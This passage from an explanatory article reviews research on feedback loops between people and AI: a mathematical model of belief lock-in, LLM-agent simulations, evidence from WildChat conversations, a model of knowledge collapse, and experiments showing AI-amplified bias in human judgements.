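The second equation gives *b* = λ₂*a*/η. Putting this into the first gives η² = (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, so the largest eigenvalue is the square root of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. It is greater than 1, and the echo grows, when

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Tracing one unit of the AI's confidence gives the same result. The unit reaches *N* − 1 people, who each count λ₂ of it, and the AI then counts λ₁ of what each person reports back. After this round trip, one unit has become (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. With 101 agents and both weights at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Lock-in therefore needs weights only slightly above 0.1, so it can occur even when people and the AI discount each other's reports almost tenfold.

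Qiu and colleagues ran 15 numerical simulations at each of three values around the threshold:

| (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Old evidence after each round trip | Where the shared estimate goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Loses 10% of its weight | Towards the truth |
| 1.0 | Keeps its weight | Towards the truth, with too much confidence |
| 1.1 | Gains 10% in weight | To a wrong value, in every run |

Above the threshold, the earliest measurements matter most because they have been fed back and amplified the most times. If the product is 2, evidence doubles in weight with every round trip. In the long run, half of the weight falls on measurements from the first round trip, a quarter on those from the second and an eighth on those from the third. However long people keep measuring, they in effect average only a few rounds, so the random errors in those rounds never cancel out. After 20 round trips, their confidence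 has grown about a millionfold, while the real evidence has grown only twentyfold.

Under the theorem, the estimate has no chance of settling exactly on the truth, but it can still be very close. With 101 agents, a product of 2 and equally noisy measurements, the final error would typically be about a twentieth of that of a single measurement, because the independent errors of 100 people largely cancel even within one round. Lock-in is more dangerous when early errors are shared. If the first reports on a price rise all give the same wrong cause, later and better reports may carry too little weight to correct them.

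The result also applies only to the aggregate estimates, which are the ones the proof deals with. The theorem as printed refers to the private estimates, but these are plain averages of independent measurements and always approach the truth. Everyone in the model would therefore find the right answer by ignoring the AI and relying on their own evidence.

### Do the assumptions hold?

A large number of users makes the threshold easier to pass if the AI adds up their confidence, but not if it averages their reports. With averaging, each person gets a weight of 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence, however many users there were. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as a group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. The main question is therefore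 whether training treats a million similar ratings as far stronger evidence than a hundred, when all the raters may have read the same chatbot.

The basic model also keeps trust fixed. An appendix extends the proof to trust that differs between people and changes over time, as long as it changes slowly and the echo stays above the threshold by some margin. These conditions exclude the case where people catch the AI in a mistake and stop believing it. If trust fell below the threshold, the old echo would shrink with every round trip, and new measurements would eventually determine the estimate again.

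Real people also update less smoothly than the agents do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked repeatedly with an AI, and found that their reported beliefs often didn't change at all. Some of this may be because people reported their beliefs coarsely on a slider. But occasional large changes could have the same average effect as steady small ones. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's opposing stance in 21% of cases.

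The assumption that nobody discounts the echo need not hold, because models can be trained to recognize repeated evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to distinguish new observations from repeats of old ones, and compared these models with copies trained only to give the right probabilities. After eight repeats of the same evidence, the log-odds of the Qwen3-4B comparison copy had drifted by 1.01 on average, enough to move a belief from 50% to 73%. The version trained to recognize repeats drifted by 0.09, enough to move it only to 52%. The models trained this way still responded to new evidence. They also drifted less in a simulated feedback loop where people repeated an answer more often when the model was more confident in it.

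However, every prompt in these tests stated which report came from which other report, and real training data rarely contain this information. When a journalist rewords a chatbot's list of films, as in the example from *RAG Collapse*, nothing in the text shows that the list repeats the chatbot's.

The model also lacks outside correction. Its agents gather fresh evidence, but nobody ever tests the shared estimate against reality and throws it out. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues in which people can do this. The paradox is that easy copying may leave a population no better off on average, because copying becomes less reliable as fewer people learn for themselves. It persisted when people could also copy an AI that followed the population's average, but disappeared when they could override the AI and learn afresh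 after a copied answer had failed. This remedy depends on people noticing the failure, which is easier with a bad recipe than with a bad theory of inflation, which someone can hold for years without being let down by it.

Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion could also prevent lock-in. They leave open how these would interact with the loop.

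### A hundred simulated people and one authority

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. They included whether population decline is good for future young people and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice, failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

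In each round, the authority read beliefs from the group and stated its own, and each agent then revised its view. GPT-4.1 scored every belief on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions. On all four topics, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the agents started in two opposed camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds they had gathered around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs.

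The instructions made this result likely. They described the authority as an expert, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, banned agents from replying that the issue is complex, and required an unambiguous stance. Agents under those rules can hardly settle on a nuanced view, so the extreme endpoints may come from the prompt. The agents also changed their views very easily. In one published exchange, an agent with only "slightly elevated" trust believed that Ginsburg's pride had damaged her legacy. After the authority called her decision resilient and dedicated, the agent immediately agreed that her resilience justified it.

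The agents received no new evidence during the simulation, although in the mathematical model they receive some at every step. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include new evidence, because a belief is locked in only if contrary evidence does not change it. So far the simulation shows that deferential agents converge when they all consult one source that adjusts to their beliefs.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

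The study's third part uses WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models on another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. It scored users' messages by lineage diversity, which is lower when the concepts are concentrated in fewer branches of a tree.

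The researchers first tested whether diversity fell over time. On the main measure, it fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. Across all concepts, however, the GPT-3.5 trend was downward when the researchers kept the apparently automated conversations and upward when they removed them.

The second test used a regression kink design to check whether the trend in diversity changed slope on the dates when the website switched to a new model version. This method fits one curve before the date and another after it, then tests whether their slopes differ where they meet. If diversity had been falling by one point a month and began falling by three points a month right after a switch, gradual influences, such as a slow change in who uses the site, couldn't easily explain the difference.

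Qiu and colleagues could test three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the slope turned downwards at all three. The evidence was weaker for the last GPT-3.5 switch, where several other measures showed no significant change and one pointed upwards.

A third analysis followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each version switch affected the diversity of a given person's messages. It controlled for the person's identity, the date, the language and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were significant:

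| Measure of diversity | Direction after a switch | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, moral and political concepts (main measure) | Down | 0.07 |
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | Down | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, without apparent automated use | Down | 0.35 |
| Depth in the concept tree | Down | 0.98 |
| Entropy of broad topics | Down | 0.04 |
| Share of topics that two conversations don't have in common | Down | 0.03 |

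The six measures overlap heavily, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be. The entropy estimate, one of the two significant ones, implies that the effective number of topics falls by 7 to 10% with each switch, depending on the units. The main measure's estimate is based on 181 people.

### What else changes when a version changes

Even a real bend in the curve on a switch date could have a cause other than a feedback loop. A new version may write better code, refuse different requests or give longer answers, so people may bring it different questions. They may also move certain tasks from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 or back. Qiu and colleagues consider whether dividing tasks between the models in this way explains the opposite trends, but doubt that it accounts for the large difference on moral and political concepts.

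The analysis also assumes that each new version learned from newer user data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations themselves, but argue that this doesn't matter if WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. Even if they do, a version switch doesn't show that OpenAI trained the new version on recent messages or ratings, or that these were enough to change its answers. If an update changed only the model's safety training or its speed, users' beliefs returning to the model would not have caused the bend in the curve.

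The measures also track which concepts people mention, not what they believe about them, so falling diversity could mean only that people have found the few tasks a chatbot helps them with most. In another analysis, diversity fell with greater use among heavy users but rose with greater use among light users. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some light users found the chatbot unhelpful and left, which would distort the pattern.

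Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. Chatbot companies could find out more by keeping randomly chosen users on the old version for longer, so that users of the old and new versions ask questions in the same weeks. A stronger test of the whole loop would be to train two versions that differ only in whether they learned from recent user data. Outsiders could run smaller trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

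### When cheap answers come from the middle

People can lose rare knowledge even if the AI never learns from them. In Peterson's model, price causes this loss. He represents everything worth knowing as a bell-shaped distribution, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. He calls the shape a metaphor, but it lets him measure how much of the tails a community still knows.

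The model has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds. In each round, a person can pay for a sample from the full distribution, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. AI samples come only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which excludes more than two fifths of the distribution. Public knowledge is a smoothed curve of the 100 most recent samples. People earn more the further their sample moves that curve towards the truth, so exploring a neglected tail becomes profitable.

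This incentive could prevent collapse, but people learn about it slowly. They estimate the value of each kind of sample from past rounds, and in the default setting they move the estimate 5% of the way toward the latest result. (The printed formula moves it in the wrong direction, presumably by mistake.) Every ten rounds a new generation also arrives, treats the existing public curve as the whole of knowledge, and searches only within its limits.

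Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves with no overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. Peterson reports the last two as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first. Rounding can explain the 2.3 but not the 3.2, because 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

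Three other settings change the outcome:

- **Speed of learning.** When people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, they go back to full samples, and this can make up for a larger discount.
- **Width of the AI's answers.** If AI samples cover two standard deviations on either side, the harm is minimal. If they cover only a quarter of one, it is severe.
- **Turnover.** Without new generations, the tails thin out but the loss doesn't get worse over time. With them it does, though it matters little whether they arrive every three rounds or every 20.

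Peterson's "generations" can be human generations or layers of AI processing, as when a person reads an AI summary of an AI-written article based on AI-edited Wikipedia pages. Each layer can treat the previous one as the full range of knowledge.

The discount, the width of the AI's answers and the speed of learning are all assumptions, so the numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model also assumes that people have an alternative source covering the full range of views, which they may not. Someone who would otherwise have read one newspaper might learn more about the tails from a chatbot. The model does show that cheaper access can leave a community knowing less, even when each person chooses sensibly given the information they have.

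In the economic model of *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, AI advice replaces people's own learning, and the trouble comes instead from AI that is too accurate. MIT's summary describes a "sweet spot" of modest accuracy and a tipping point below which learning and knowledge decline together. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that this result depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which the economists didn't measure. It also objects to their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is increasingly hard to defend. The first objection applies to Peterson too, since nobody has measured how many people stop looking for rare knowledge when common knowledge becomes easier to get.

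### Bias that grows between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes several experiments, with 1,401 participants in all, that tracked a belief as it passed from people to an AI and back. In the first, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

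The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as "sad". They then showed its classifications to 50 new people, who had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time beforehand. During the sessions with the AI, that figure averaged 56%, and it reached 61% in the last block of trials. Participants gave these answers before seeing how the AI had classified the same faces, so they had picked up its bias and weren't just copying its answers.

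The network amplified the bias because it was trained to be right as often as possible. If labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", the best guess is always "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such labels, it did answer "sad" every time. When the labels were accurate and 53% were "sad", the bias stayed at three points. A language model that draws its answers in proportion to its training data wouldn't amplify a bias in this way, but preference training could have a similar effect because it also rewards a single best guess.

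To separate the effect of the AI's answers from the effect of the name "AI", the researchers ran the last stage in four versions:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "Sad" answers in the last block | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 55% | 17% |
| People | AI | 55% | 32% |
| People | Another person | No significant rise | 11% |

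The label mattered more than the answers for whether people yielded immediately, but both contributed to the bias people learned over time. In Qiu's model, this means people gave a higher trust weight to the same answers when they believed an AI had produced them.

In a second study, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen were going right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points raised their own error in that direction by about 2 points, and by 5 points in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm made them more accurate. Participants underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

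A third study showed participants pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men made up 85% of the pictures. After viewing each picture for 1.5 seconds, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% beforehand. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

These studies follow bias from people to an AI and on to other people, but not back into an AI. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the more biased participants' responses, which would have shown whether the bias keeps growing or levels off. They also didn't test how long the bias lasts. The face and dot tasks have right answers, so the results show growing error rather than a shrinking range of defensible views.

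Later work supports the claim that AI output influences people's beliefs and decisions. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, gave 782 people recommendations based on character descriptions from GPT-3.5. Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes strengthened the stereotyping in people's first impressions, while recommendations that went against them eliminated or reversed it. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people copied a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly. It argues that such decisions then return to training data, but the experiments it describes test only the influence on people.

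*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this influence outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. As with the one-word census, agreement between chatbots is therefore only weak evidence that their answer is right.

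Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. After allowing for that, the crowd moved by only 0.2 percentage points for every 10 points between it and the models, which was indistinguishable from zero. The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Spiro took the second reading of the crowd's forecasts in early February 2023, only about two months after the launch. The study also compared the crowd with models from 2024 and 2025, which no forecaster could have consulted at the time.
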